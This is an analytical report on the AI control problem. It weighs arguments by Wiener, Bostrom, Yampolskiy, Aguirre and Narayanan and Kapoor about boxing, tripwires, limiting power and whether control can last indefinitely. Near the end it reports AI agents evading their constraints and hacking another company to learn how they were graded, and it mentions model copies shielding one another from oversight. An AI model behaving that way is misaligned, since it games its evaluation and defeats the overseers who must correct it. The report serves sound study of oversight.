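# Can a less capable agent keep a more capable one under control indefinitely? The trade-off between control and innovation

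## The question and the terms needed to answer it

In writing on artificial intelligence, the control problem is how people can direct, correct and, if necessary, stop an agent more capable than they are. Mathematicians were discussing it by the early 1950s. Patients and shareholders face a milder form of it, because they depend on surgeons and managers who know more than they do. With AI, the gap in capability may grow far wider than any gap between people, and those who hope to stay in control usually hope to do so permanently.

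Suppose the operator of a regional power grid has two hours before a storm arrives. An AI system proposes a sequence of 900 switching operations that it forecasts will keep every hospital and pumping station supplied. The operator's engineers would never have come up with it. They can confirm that the first few dozen steps break no safety rule, but they cannot see why step 600 disconnects a line that appears to be working, and they have no time to find out. If the operator approves the plan, she is mostly trusting the system. If she uses the engineers' own plan, two districts lose power. She could demand a plan that her engineers can follow from start to finish, and she would probably get one, but it would be much like the plan they already had.

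Some writers on AI argue that nobody can control an unconstrained intelligence and that a constrained one cannot innovate. This argument, which this report calls the dilemma, is about intelligence in general, but it closely fits her position. Its defenders add that nobody has shown a weaker agent controlling a stronger one indefinitely. Stated this briefly, the argument sounds almost self-evident, partly because each of its main terms can mean several things.

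### What the words mean

*Capability* is how well an agent achieves goals across many tasks. *Power* is what the agent is able and permitted to do in the world, through tools, access, money and authority. The storm-planning system has great capability and, as long as it can only print its plan, little power. A crude timer wired to the main breakers has hardly any capability and a great deal of power. The *capability gap*, the margin by which an agent exceeds its overseer, therefore does not settle by itself who can hold whom. Someone may be right that the operator can hold the system while it prints plans, and wrong about the same system once it works the breakers directly. (The separation is not perfect. If the operator always does what the printout recommends, the printout moves the breakers too.)

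A *constraint* is a limit on an agent's actions, outputs, knowledge or goals. The dilemma treats all of these alike, but which one the operator picks matters a great deal. Requiring a human to throw every switch adds some minutes without making the plan less inventive, whereas restricting the system's output to plans her engineers can follow removes exactly the plans she wanted the system for.

*Innovation* means producing something new and valuable that the overseer could not have specified in advance. She may or may not be able to recognise it afterwards. A person who could not have cut a key can still try it in the lock, and an overseer who can test work in this way can safely accept what she could never have produced. The storm plan is harder to check because only the storm can test it completely.

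*Control* is the overseer's ability to set limits and goals for an agent, and to correct or stop it when the two disagree. Only disagreement tests control, because an agent that happens to share all its overseer's opinions looks controlled whether or not it is. This definition doesn't require the overseer to understand every step. The operator who couldn't follow step 600 may still have control if she can halt the sequence and restore the earlier state of the grid.

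*Indefinite control* has no end date and must survive every later increase in the agent's capability. The operator needs control for only a few hours tonight. An arrangement could work very well for those hours and still be hopeless as indefinite control, because a small chance of failure in each storm, if it never shrinks, comes close to certainty over enough storms. Next year's system will also probably be more capable than tonight's. The *hazard rate* is the probability that control fails in a given period, given that it has held until then.

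### Subservience and intelligence

In 1951, Alan Turing imagined that people might "keep the machines in a subservient position" by turning off the power at strategic moments, but he thought that even then we would feel greatly humbled as a species (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*). In 1960, Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), explained why an off switch might not be enough.

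Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, concluded that learning machines capable of originality escape the "completely effective control" of their makers. He was responding to a popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine except what people have put into it. People found this reassuring, because a machine without originality would presumably stay open to human interference at any time. Wiener's counterexample was a program that learned to play checkers. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat the person who had programmed it, and its opponents reported originality in both its tactics and the way it weighted its strategy. The example links innovation to loss of control, but its support for that link is limited, because the program surpassed its maker at only one game, had no power, and could have been unplugged by anybody.

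Wiener's argument about timing is stronger. People may well come to understand what a machine is doing, but their criticism "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". A switch is useless to someone who lacks the information to decide when to use it. Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles work but he cannot sense their position, so he cannot stand. He also described a bottle factory set to maximise output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The grid operator's ability to halt at step 600 is likewise useful only if somebody can tell by step 599 that the sequence needs halting. A machine can create this problem through speed alone, even if it is no more intelligent than people.

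The best-known lines come from Wiener's passage on slavery. He wrote that a slaveholder wants a slave who is both intelligent enough to help with his tasks and subservient, but that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He supposed that clever Greek philosopher slaves must often have dominated their less intelligent Roman masters. He named no slave or master, so this is an inference and carries little weight as history. Even in his account, the slave gained influence over the master's actions while the master kept the legal power. Read literally, the quoted line rules out only the combination of complete subservience and complete intelligence. It leaves open how much of each can coexist, so it describes a trade-off. Wiener's practical advice fits that reading. He wanted human understanding of machines to keep pace with their performance, and where people could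 not interfere in time, he wanted them to be quite sure that the purpose they had put into the machine was the one they really desired.

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Turing during the war, opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. By "ultraintelligent" he meant able to surpass by far all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, which could design better ones again, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good argued that people would then never need to invent anything else, provided that the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*).

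The condition is odd because it relies on the agent under control to supply the method for controlling it. People have little immediate need for the method if the machine is already docile, and no good reason to believe what it tells them if it isn't. A more charitable reading is that people might use a machine that is docile now to learn how to control its successors, which may not be. That is a real strategy, but it depends entirely on the first machine's goals.

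### Limiting what a system can do and shaping what it wants

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the subject its standard division in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A superintelligence is a system that exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive tasks. Bostrom sorted the ways of controlling one into *capability control*, which limits what the system can do, and *motivation selection*, or motivation control, which shapes what it wants to do. ("Wants" need not imply an inner life. It refers to the goals that the system's behaviour serves.)

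*Superintelligence 13*, a reading group's summary of Bostrom's chapter on the subject, sets out the main kinds of capability control. Boxing minimizes the system's contact with the outside world. Incentive methods arrange its surroundings so that it benefits from cooperating. Stunting limits its faculties or its information, and tripwires are tests, run without the system's knowledge, that lead to a shutdown if it crosses some boundary. Bostrom's term "capability control" covers limits on both power and capability, since boxing reduces a system's power without changing its capability, while stunting its faculties lowers the capability itself. Boxing is difficult because a system needs some contact with the world to be useful, and even small channels are hard to close. Stunting is difficult because the system must be limited enough to be safe but capable enough to be useful, and a strong system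 may infer a great deal from very little information.

According to the same summary, all these methods seem to stall a superintelligence without giving people a way to use it fully, and a developer who applies them may fall behind one who does not. But it adds that a constrained system might be nearly as useful as an unconstrained one that shared its users' goals, or might at least help people reach a more stable situation. It also quotes the reviewer Brian Clegg, who thought that Bostrom had paid too little attention to unplugging the machine, if necessary by shutting down the power station that supplies it. Turing proposed the same remedy, and Wiener's point about timing still applies to it. In the storm case, cutting off the planner halfway through might also leave the grid in a worse state than either plan would have.

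On the motivation side, EA Forum's *Motivation selection method* lists Bostrom's four options. Direct specification means writing down the rules or goals. Domesticity means giving the system modest goals of narrow scope. Indirect normativity means specifying a procedure for the system to work out the right values, and augmentation means starting from a mind whose motives are already acceptable and making it more capable. If any of these works, the operator can approve step 600 without understanding it, because she has reason to trust the plan's purpose. But an agent with good motives is still outside its overseer's control if nobody can stop it, however well things turn out. Good motives amount to control only if the agent's goals include *deference*, which means leaving the final decision to the overseer, including a decision to switch it off.

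Bostrom thought that people would have to put either kind of method in place before a system became superintelligent because, as a commentary published by IEET (the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies) explains, the system might afterwards hold a decisive strategic advantage over them. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy reports a general agreement that capability control is temporary at best. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) collects dozens of definitions of the control problem and condenses them into the question of how humanity can remain "safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence". Because this definition includes the benefit, locking the machine away unused would not count as a solution. One of the collected definitions also requires sufficient control "indefinitely", which Yampolskiy believes nobody can achieve.

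### Losing one level of control and keeping another

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) divides control into parts, whereas most of these writers treat it as something that people have or lose. The paper defines being in control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise under this definition, because it happens whatever anyone does. The definition is wider than control over an agent, because people can be in control of their food supply without directing every machine involved in it.

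Goals form a hierarchy, from operational goals, which are concrete and procedural, through tactical and strategic goals to ideals, which supply the reasons for the rest. A delivery company can reliably get its parcels delivered without deciding how its driver steers or unloads the van. Chin and colleagues formalize this with a function *f*(*g*, *s*), which returns "yes" when *g* is a plausible goal and *s* is a system sufficient to achieve it reliably. An entity is in control of *g* if it has some such *s* available, so it can be in control of *g* without being in control of *h*, even when *h* is a sub-goal of *g*.

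So the grid operator may have lost control of which line opens at which minute and still be in control of whether the hospitals have power. Whether she is depends on four conditions that the paper sets out:

- She must be able to set goals and to re-set them when they fail.
- She needs a working loop of sensing, decision and intervention.
- Her system needs what the cyberneticist Ross Ashby called requisite variety, a range of responses wide enough for the disturbances it meets.
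- The goals of its parts must be sufficiently aligned with hers.

Failing at a small goal can also make an agent fail at the larger goals that goal serves, unless the agent can re-set its goals. In one of the paper's examples, a tourist who meets a traffic jam can change the route to save the flight, or change the flight to save the holiday. If the tourist refuses to leave the original road, they lose both the flight and the holiday.

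The paper also presents the dilemma as a matter of degree. It distinguishes what a system *can* do from what it *will* do. A heater, for example, may be powerful enough to warm a room in a blizzard but have settings that never let it run at full power. Enforcing alignment on a subordinate typically narrows what it will do, which reduces its ability to deal with surprises, so an overseer often cannot maximise both alignment and that ability. Sometimes, however, restrictions also reduce control. Knowledge workers may need more freedom to find the best solution to a complex problem, and a manager who restricts them needlessly can lose innovation as well as control of the higher goal that the restrictions were supposed to protect.

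It is uncertain how far this applies to a superintelligence, because the argument is conceptual and most of its examples do not involve an agent far more capable than its controller. The company's driver is not vastly more intelligent than the company, and the shepherd who moves a flock without directing each sheep is much more intelligent than the sheep. The example of the knowledge workers comes closest. The examples show that one party can choose the ends while another chooses the means, but not that this division lasts when the agent choosing the means can outthink the person choosing the ends. An agent that decides which options the operator sees already has some influence over what she decides to want. Chin and colleagues recognise this danger and give the example of governments that rely on AI recommendations when deciding whether to resort to force, where the goal at stake is strategic.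 They also point out that people can lose control without any machine gaining it, as when AI-generated fake evidence overwhelms a court.

### Three separate questions

The dilemma combines three questions that can have different answers. Can the weaker party control the stronger one at all, that is, correct or stop it when they disagree? How much useful work does that control prevent the stronger party from doing? How long can the control last as the stronger party keeps improving?

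An overseer can probably control a system easily, perhaps for a long time, if it may answer only yes or no to questions the overseer has chosen, but this gives up nearly everything else the system could have done. The grid operator with a dependable way of halting the sequence might control tonight's system while giving up almost none of its usefulness, yet fail to control its successor. Evidence on one question can also leave another unanswered. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's claim that there are hardly any precedents for a less intelligent party controlling a more intelligent one bears on whether such control is possible and whether it lasts, but not on how much usefulness the operator's constraints would sacrifice.

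## The case that lasting control is impossible

Roman Yampolskiy argues that a weaker party cannot control a much stronger one, let alone do so indefinitely. He told the podcast The Great Simplification (2026) that he needed almost a decade to reach this view. Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, the journal version of his 2020 paper, describes the dilemma as "unrestricted intelligence cannot be controlled and restricted intelligence cannot outperform". Much of the article surveys quotations and results from other fields, from control theory to astronomy, so readers have to piece the argument together before they can test it.

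### The argument in steps

Arranged to be as strong as possible, it runs roughly like this:

1. If development continues, people will build an agent more capable than themselves in nearly every field, and it will go on improving.
2. To control it, they must be able to tell in time which of its actions they would reject.
3. They can tell this only if they match the agent's capability, or if they restrict it to actions that they are able to check.
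4. People do not match it, and any machine that does match it needs a controller of its own.
5. An agent restricted to actions that people can check loses most of the advantage that made it worth building.
6. Every safeguard has flaws, a more capable agent is better at finding them, and a single failure could be permanent.

So people cannot keep control of a more capable agent indefinitely and also enjoy what its greater capability offers.

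The case relies heavily on the claim that overseers must either be as capable as the agent or restrict it. In an article he co-wrote for the magazine Nautilus, Yampolskiy argues that controlling a superintelligence would require people to explain its choices, predict them, and verify both the explanations and the predictions. Prediction supposedly fails because anyone able to predict a superintelligence's actions would have to be as intelligent as it is.

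Yampolskiy argued on the podcast that the developer of a flight-scheduling tool can list the ways it might go wrong and test for them, but nobody can do this for a system that does new physics, because nobody knows what it will come up with. The 2022 article argues more generally that developers could in theory counter every bad choice a narrow system might make, because its range of choices is finite. A general system has no such limit, and an attacker needs to find only one gap.

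The point about testing is good, but the point about prediction proves less than it seems to. A weak chess player who can't predict a champion's moves can still predict with great confidence who will win. An overseer mostly needs this coarser kind of prediction. The grid operator doesn't need to know which line the storm planner will open at step 600 if she has good grounds to believe that no step will cut off a hospital. Yampolskiy himself grants that unpredictability still allows statistical forecasts that are better than random. His case is therefore stronger if it rests on the difficulty of checking, but his proof about prediction doesn't show whether checking requires equal capability.

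### From "outperform" to "innovate"

According to the dilemma, a constrained intelligence cannot "innovate", but in the 2022 article Yampolskiy wrote that it cannot "outperform". He doesn't specify what it cannot outperform.

If he means the same system without its restrictions, the claim is close to arithmetic. Let *U* be the set of actions open to the unrestricted system, *R* the smaller set that the restrictions leave, and *v*(*x*) the value of action *x* to the overseer. Then

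max *v*(*x*) over *R* ≤ max *v*(*x*) over *U*,

because taking options away never improves the best one. But the two sides can be equal, if the restrictions remove only actions that the overseer didn't want. The inequality also concerns the best available action, which a system will choose only if it is pursuing *v*. If it is pursuing something else, the overseer may do better with the restricted version.

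If Yampolskiy means that a restricted system cannot outperform people, he contradicts himself, since his conclusion recommends research on collections of narrow systems that keep superhuman performance in certain domains. A claim about competition fits the rest of the article best. He argues that friendliness is an additional limitation on performance, so less restricted designs would dominate in the long term. That is a serious worry for any developer with rivals, though it would be much less serious if they all accepted the same limits.

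The word "innovate" makes this a much stronger claim. If a constrained system clearly produced even one new and valuable thing that its overseer could not have specified, that would refute the claim that such systems cannot innovate. Yampolskiy doesn't appear to believe the stronger claim. On The Great Simplification, he said that people could get all the economic and knowledge benefits from systems that are superintelligent but narrow. His example was a system that can only fold proteins. That is a severe constraint on capability, and he expects such tools to help cure diseases.

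### Four kinds of control

Yampolskiy argues that unrestricted intelligence cannot be controlled. He imagines a passenger in a self-driving car who orders, "Please stop the car!" and distinguishes four kinds of control by how the car responds.

| Kind of control | What the car does | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops immediately, even in the middle of the highway | It takes the order almost literally |
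| Implicit | Stops at the first safe opportunity, perhaps on the shoulder | It obeys, but with some common sense |
| Aligned | Pulls over at the first rest stop | It infers that the passenger probably wants a restroom |
| Delegated | Stops at the gym without waiting for an order | It believes that the passenger would benefit from a workout |

As control moves from explicit to delegated, the car relies more on its own judgement and the passenger decides less. Yampolskiy argues that explicit and delegated control both fail, and that implicit and aligned control, which lie between them, only trade one failure against the other.

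He argues against explicit control with a paradox modelled on "This sentence is false". Someone orders the AI to disobey, and whether it obeys or disobeys, it violates the order. But the paradox has nothing to do with intelligence. The same order would defeat a very simple machine or a well-trained dog, and nobody would conclude that the dog's owner had lost control of it. The paradox shows that no agent can carry out every sentence someone might utter, but a passenger who can withdraw such an order and still stop the car keeps all the control that matters.

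In discussing delegated control, Yampolskiy criticizes a proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that an AI should carry out what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. He argues that an AI serving this extrapolated humanity would conflict with present humanity and might in effect replace it. This is a fair objection to a system that imposes the wishes of hypothetical people on real ones. But he goes too far when he adds that an ideal adviser must have different values from ours because otherwise it would not be very useful. A doctor can want exactly what the patient wants and still be useful, because she knows more about how to get it. The storm planner is useful to the grid operator for the same reason.

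Yampolskiy concludes that "humanity is either protected or respected, but not both." The car that pulls onto the shoulder seems to protect and respect its passenger to a reasonable degree. His reply is that it guarantees neither, and he sets out to prove that safety and control cannot both hold "with 100% certainty". The car example also leaves out the most important test of control, disagreement. Suppose the car heads for the rest stop and the passenger says, "No, here." The passenger still has the final decision if the car then stops as soon as it safely can, but has lost control if it drives on, no matter how much the car inferred beforehand or how well.

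### The curves and the equilibrium

Yampolskiy illustrates the trade-off with a graph in which a system's autonomy rises and human control falls as the system becomes more capable. The curves are not based on measurements, so they can't show how steeply control falls or whether better methods would shift the control curve.

They also use "safety" differently from the car example. In that example, literal obedience was dangerous because people give bad orders, and a car with more discretion protected its passenger better. In his discussion of the graph, increased autonomy is "synonymous with decreased safety". Both can be true, because discretion protects people from their own mistakes while exposing them to the machine's. But only the second danger matters to whether a weaker party can control a stronger one, because an overseer whose terrible order is carried out exactly is still in control,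 and is responsible for the result.

He allows for an equilibrium between the extremes, where people give up some capability in return for some control and allow the system some autonomy. Such a system, he writes, could be "very beneficial and present only a limited degree of risk". In Daily Philosophy's *The Uncontrollability of AI*, a short restatement of the argument, he calls the equilibrium "our best chance to protect our species". This is hard to reconcile with a strict dilemma. If a partly restricted system can be both very beneficial and only slightly risky, people do not have to choose between control and usefulness, and the practical question is how much of one they must give up for the other.

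The equilibrium is at a particular level of capability, so people can stay there only if capability stops rising or if they find ways to keep more control at each level. Yampolskiy doubts that they can find such ways.

### How much control is enough

He also writes that open-ended decision making and control are "not compatible by definition". Whether this is true depends on which definition of control he means, and the article contains at least two. Under the more demanding one, complete control means being able to set every relevant aspect of an intelligence. His examples are fixing its IQ between 70 and 80, removing its ability to remember faces, and choosing any set of values for it. Open-ended decisions are uncontrolled under this definition, but so are the decisions of every employee and every child.

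A few lines later he gives a more useful definition: remaining in control means, most importantly, having the final say in what the system does or doesn't do. That definition allows for open-ended decisions. An editor, for example, can have the final say over a novel she could not have written. A superintelligence might still take the final say away from people, but someone who claims that it would has to show how, rather than infer it from the meaning of a word.

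In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider also argues that complete control is unattainable, defining it as full predictability of an AI's actions and total adherence to safety requirements. Hardly anyone has that much control over anything complicated. Hospitals and airlines have much less, and they remain in control because they notice most errors and can recover from them.

Yampolskiy answers that where the possible harm is the end of humanity, "there is no such thing as partial safety". Airlines can learn from a crash, but people might have no chance to learn from losing control of a superintelligence. This is the best reason for holding AI to a higher standard than airlines, but it doesn't make every error fatal, and people might catch and correct thousands of them. His conclusion requires that at least one error eventually escapes every attempt to correct it, and that the chance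 of this doesn't shrink fast enough as people improve their safeguards.

### The regress of controllers

Yampolskiy argues that if people cannot control a superintelligence themselves, building a machine to do it would not solve the problem. He says the machine would have to be at least as smart as the superintelligence, so it would need a controller too, and so on without end.

The argument rests on the premise that one agent can control another only if it is at least as capable. People are less capable than the agent they want to control, so they need a machine at least as capable as that agent to control it for them. But that machine is also more capable than people, so they cannot control it either and must build another, which leaves them with the same problem. He also argues that people would need a well-controlled super-superintelligence before they could design a controlled superintelligence.

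If the rule is true, people can't control even the first agent, so the regress is hardly necessary. It shows only that adding machines doesn't get around the rule. The argument therefore depends on whether the rule is true. Yampolskiy supports it with a theorem from cybernetics that a good regulator must contain a model of what it regulates, but mostly he asserts it: "Whoever is more intelligent will be in control". *On Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2020), another version of the 2020 paper, includes among its opening epigraphs a similar claim by the inventor Ray Kurzweil that a greater intelligence will always find a way around the measures of a lesser one.

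Some controlling mechanisms have no intelligence at all. A relay that disconnects a power line when the current gets too high doesn't need to be cleverer than the storm planner, but the planner must be unable to reach it or talk anyone into removing it. A superintelligence might eventually manage one or the other, but that would depend on its power and opportunities, and the rule is only about capability. Supporters of chains of overseers reject the rule more directly, holding that an overseer can check an agent somewhat more capable than itself, so the gap in capability at each link can be small.

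The rule is also too permissive because it allows an equally capable agent to act as controller, so a second copy of the agent could watch the first. On the podcast, however, Yampolskiy suggested that copies of one model might easily treat each other as the same individual and protect one another. In that case, a capable controller would help only if it were also loyal to the people who rely on it.

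AIs may also face the regress. Yampolskiy quotes the economist Joshua Gans, who pointed out that an AI has its own control problem if it switches on a more powerful AI. An agent that cared about its goals and believed Yampolskiy's rule would have a reason not to build a stronger successor, which would slow the growth in capability that he assumes. An agent that could improve itself while keeping its goals would not have this reason to stop.

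### Who has to prove what

Yampolskiy says that computer scientists normally show that a problem does not belong to a class of unsolvable problems before they invest in solving it. Nobody has done this for AI control. He therefore places the burden of proof on those who say control is possible, and would ideally like a constructive proof, one that shows how to do it. According to *There is no Proof that AI can be Controlled*, the publisher's announcement of his book *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*, he concludes that nobody should develop AI without proof that it can be controlled.

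This combines a rule about what to do with a rule about what to believe. The rule about what to do is reasonable. An aviation authority can refuse to certify a new aircraft because nobody has shown it to be safe, without claiming that it will crash. It requires the people who want to carry passengers to produce the evidence, and the case for requiring evidence is stronger when a technology could endanger everyone alive.

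As a rule about what to believe, the burden of proof doesn't support Yampolskiy's conclusion. Near the beginning of the article he writes that nobody knows the status of the control problem with any confidence, but by the end he writes that no safe design for superintelligence exists in the whole space of possible designs. The lack of a proof that control is possible doesn't justify the second claim. That claim is very strong and carries its own burden of proof, as Yudkowsky pointed out in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes. It covers every approach that anyone will ever think of, and one counterexample would refute it. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, whom Yampolskiy also quotes, argued that early failures to solve a problem are weak evidence of its difficulty unless they produce proofs of impossibility. Yampolskiy believes he has such proofs, so his case for impossibility has to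 rest on them and on the steps set out above, regardless of who bears the burden of proof.

The standard he sets may also be impossible to meet. Elsewhere in the article he argues that even if people built a safe system, they could not prove it was safe. He says that a proof that control is possible in principle would refute him, but that differs from proving that a particular system is controllable. If developers must prove this about their own systems before they may proceed, then on his view they could never proceed, and it would be clearer to call the requirement a ban than a burden of proof.

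### Recent versions of the case

*Control Inversion* (2025), by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, makes a broader case. Aguirre leads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI. He argues that people have meaningful control over a system only if they can understand it, change its goals, set bounds on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down. The title refers to his claim that people who build superintelligent agents in the hope of gaining power would lose power to them.

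Aguirre's first argument is close to Yampolskiy's. He treats control as a contest that people would lose to a faster opponent that was better at strategy. His second argument doesn't assume any conflict. Even if a superintelligence meant well, he argues, it would think so much faster and more deeply than people that their control would be either impossible or nominal. The grid operator who approves 900 steps because she has no time to read them already faces a mild version of this problem. She has lost most of her understanding of the plan but may still be able to halt it, so a person can lose one of the five abilities and keep another. Aguirre's second argument therefore also depends on the claim that people who don't understand a system won't know when to override it, which is Wiener's earlier point about timing.

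His remaining argument is that companies and countries in a race have strong reasons to delegate more decisions to AI and to neglect control. Yampolskiy makes a similar practical argument. He estimated that about 1% of AI researchers were concerned with safety, because a large machine-learning conference drew some 10,000 people and its safety workshop perhaps 100. He calculated that even if each safety-minded researcher were ten times as productive as the others, the chance that the first general AI would come from researchers who had designed it for safety would be at most 9%. Workshop attendance is a poor guide to who will build such a system or how, so the number deserves little weight. Arguments about races and priorities may be correct, but they don't show that control is impossible, because they concern what people are likely to do, which better rules or incentives could change.

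Yampolskiy's statements in September 2026 were, if anything, firmer than his papers. He compared controlled superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, saying its builders would need a "perpetual safety machine" that never failed, however advanced the AI became and whoever attacked it. When the interviewer asked about his estimate of a 99% chance of human extinction, he said the number expresses this impossibility, so it should not be read as a calibrated forecast. Physicists reject perpetual motion because it would violate extremely well-tested laws. There is no comparable law of control, so the comparison makes his claim sound better established than it is. Even if there were such a law, extinction would need a separate argument, because he wrote in 2022 that losing control to AI does not necessarily mean existential risk.

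He also said that he knew of no proposed solution that could scale to superintelligence. Many proposals exist, but he is right that nobody has demonstrated one on a superintelligent system, and nobody can until such a system exists. As evidence, he cited an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In his account, thousands of AI agents worked together for four months to get around their constraints, and people failed to notice. One failure doesn't show that all confinement must fail. The delay in detecting it is more worrying, because an off switch doesn't help while nobody knows there is a reason to use it.

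Yampolskiy proposes permanently banning general superintelligence and using narrow tools instead. The ban would have to last forever, and a single violation might defeat it, so his objection to a perpetual safety machine seems to apply to the ban too. His own remarks suggest a reply. He said that people have never managed to make one another safe, but that a group can control any individual because people are roughly similar in power and intelligence. Until someone builds a machine far more capable than people, a ban among people therefore has better prospects than control over such a machine would.

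## The case for limiting power instead of intelligence

An agent can be intelligent without being powerful. A chess engine can beat every person alive and still have no influence over anything except the game. Yampolskiy's rule that the more intelligent party will be in control holds only if intelligence brings power. Several writers base their case for control on the difference between the two. They argue that a capable agent is dangerous only through its power, so overseers can limit that power without reducing its capability, mostly with methods that engineers already use on other machines.

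In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recalls being asked what intelligence is and giving a common answer, the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of domains. The other person replied that, by this definition, Donald Trump must be the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. These men get things done largely because of the offices they hold, so a fair measure of capability has to compare agents that have the same tools and authority. But none of the three began with that power. An agent that starts with very little power may also be good at getting more, and the case for limiting power depends on whether overseers can prevent that.

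### Breaking the link between capability and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a widely read version of the case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to have large effects, but over decades. They see it as a tool that people can keep control of without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

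Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capability will probably keep increasing indefinitely. In their account, disaster takes two steps. Growing capability first gives AI systems more and more power, and this power then leads to a loss of control. People who fear superintelligence tend to have little hope of preventing the first step, so they concentrate on alignment, which means making a system act as its developers or users intend. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent the first step. They expect less from alignment, partly because a model often lacks the context needed to recognise harm. A request for a persuasive email, for instance, doesn't show whether the user is marketing something or phishing for passwords. Email filters and browser protections work without that context, and Narayanan and Kapoor think similar outside defences would also protect people against a system with bad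 goals.

Most of the recommended methods for limiting a system's power fall between two extremes. At one, the system makes all the safety decisions itself. At the other, a person approves every action, which removes most of the benefit of automation, so the person either starts approving actions without checking them or loses out to a competitor with a less safe product. The methods in between include audits, monitoring that calls in a person when something looks wrong, and circuit breakers that halt operations when a measurement crosses a threshold. Under the principle of *least privilege*, from computer security, each system gets only the access its task requires. Designers can also make actions reversible.

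They also doubt that the capability gap will ever be very large, because they compare AI with people who use AI, not with unaided people. A person adds hardly anything to a chess engine, but they think few real-world tasks are like chess. Where a task requires superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools for the fast part and people keep control of the whole. This is a good reason not to measure the gap against an unaided overseer. But it assumes that the AI helping the overseer is reliable and on her side, which is part of what a theory of control has to establish.

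Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, their argument supports control only for a long but limited period, and they do not claim that it can last indefinitely. They describe a world with AI far more advanced than that of 2025, and when they ask what comes after it, they answer, "We do not know." They also exclude military AI.

### Replies and revisions

The blogger Scott Alexander replied in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He and his colleagues expected AI to enter a loop of improving itself within 2 to 10 years and become so capable that any argument about what AI can't do would be irrelevant. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor answered that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. A storm planner that doubles its capability overnight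 still has no connection to the breakers. This is a good answer to the claim that self-improvement brings power automatically. It works less well against the worry that the improved planner would remove the outside limits by other means, perhaps by finding a flaw in the operator's network or by being so useful that she connects it herself.

In the same guide they wrote that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They were less confident a year later, after hundreds of OpenAI's agents got access to the internet and hacked Hugging Face to find out how OpenAI was grading them, an incident Yampolskiy also cited. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) agree with security specialists that known methods would have prevented it. But they now say that controlling AI agents is not a solved problem, and that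 control will keep pace with capability only if companies invest enough in control. They admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking.

They also admit they paid too little attention to risks while companies develop and test their systems. This admission probably weakens their original argument the most, because that argument relied on a long path from a new capability to its widespread use, with many points where people can step in. OpenAI's agents hacked another company during a test, near the start of that path.

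Kapoor and Narayanan still think investing more in control will do more good than investing more in alignment. They are somewhat reassured that the misbehaviour came to light while agents were far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their traces. That is good news, but people would not have heard about any agents that hid their traces better.

Kapoor and Narayanan oppose limiting who may have an AI system, which is different from limiting what each system may do. In May 2026 they argued in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that keeping dangerous AI capabilities out of most hands is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, but AI has no comparable physical bottleneck, and rivals can match the leading systems within months. They prefer to distribute defences across society so that no single failure is decisive.

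### A model of intelligence, knowledge and power

A researcher at the drug company Pfizer has put the case for limiting power into a formal model. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, divides an agent's impact on the world into three parts:

impact = *IKC* + *KC* + *C*

Here *I* is intelligence, *K* is knowledge relevant to the task, and *C* is the set of actions the agent can carry out, which Luuk calls control and is called power here. Each runs from 0 to 1. The term *IKC* covers what the agent achieves by discovering things, *KC* what it achieves by following known procedures, and *C* what it can do through access alone, without understanding.

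The storm planner that can only print might score *I* = 0.9, *K* = 0.8 and *C* = 0.05, which gives 0.036 + 0.04 + 0.05 = 0.126. A crude timer wired to the main breakers might score *I* = 0, *K* = 0.1 and *C* = 0.7, for a total of 0.77, or about six times as much. If the operator wires the planner to the same breakers, its impact rises to about 1.76. (The scores are invented, and Luuk presents the formula as an accounting device, not a calibrated law.)

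In the formula, *C* multiplies every term, so halving an agent's power halves its impact. This is an assumption of the model, so it can't also be evidence for limiting power. The formula also describes a single moment, so it doesn't show whether an agent with high *I* and low *C* can use its *I* to increase its *C*.

Luuk takes up that question by listing what a fast catastrophe would require. First, someone must have built a superintelligent agent. Second, the agent must already have the critical knowledge or acquire it quickly. Third, it must quickly turn that knowledge into enough power to cause a catastrophe. Fourth, it must quickly misuse that power. "Fast" means anything from minutes to a couple of weeks. Disagreements about such scenarios are about which of these steps is implausible, and Luuk argues mainly against the second and third.

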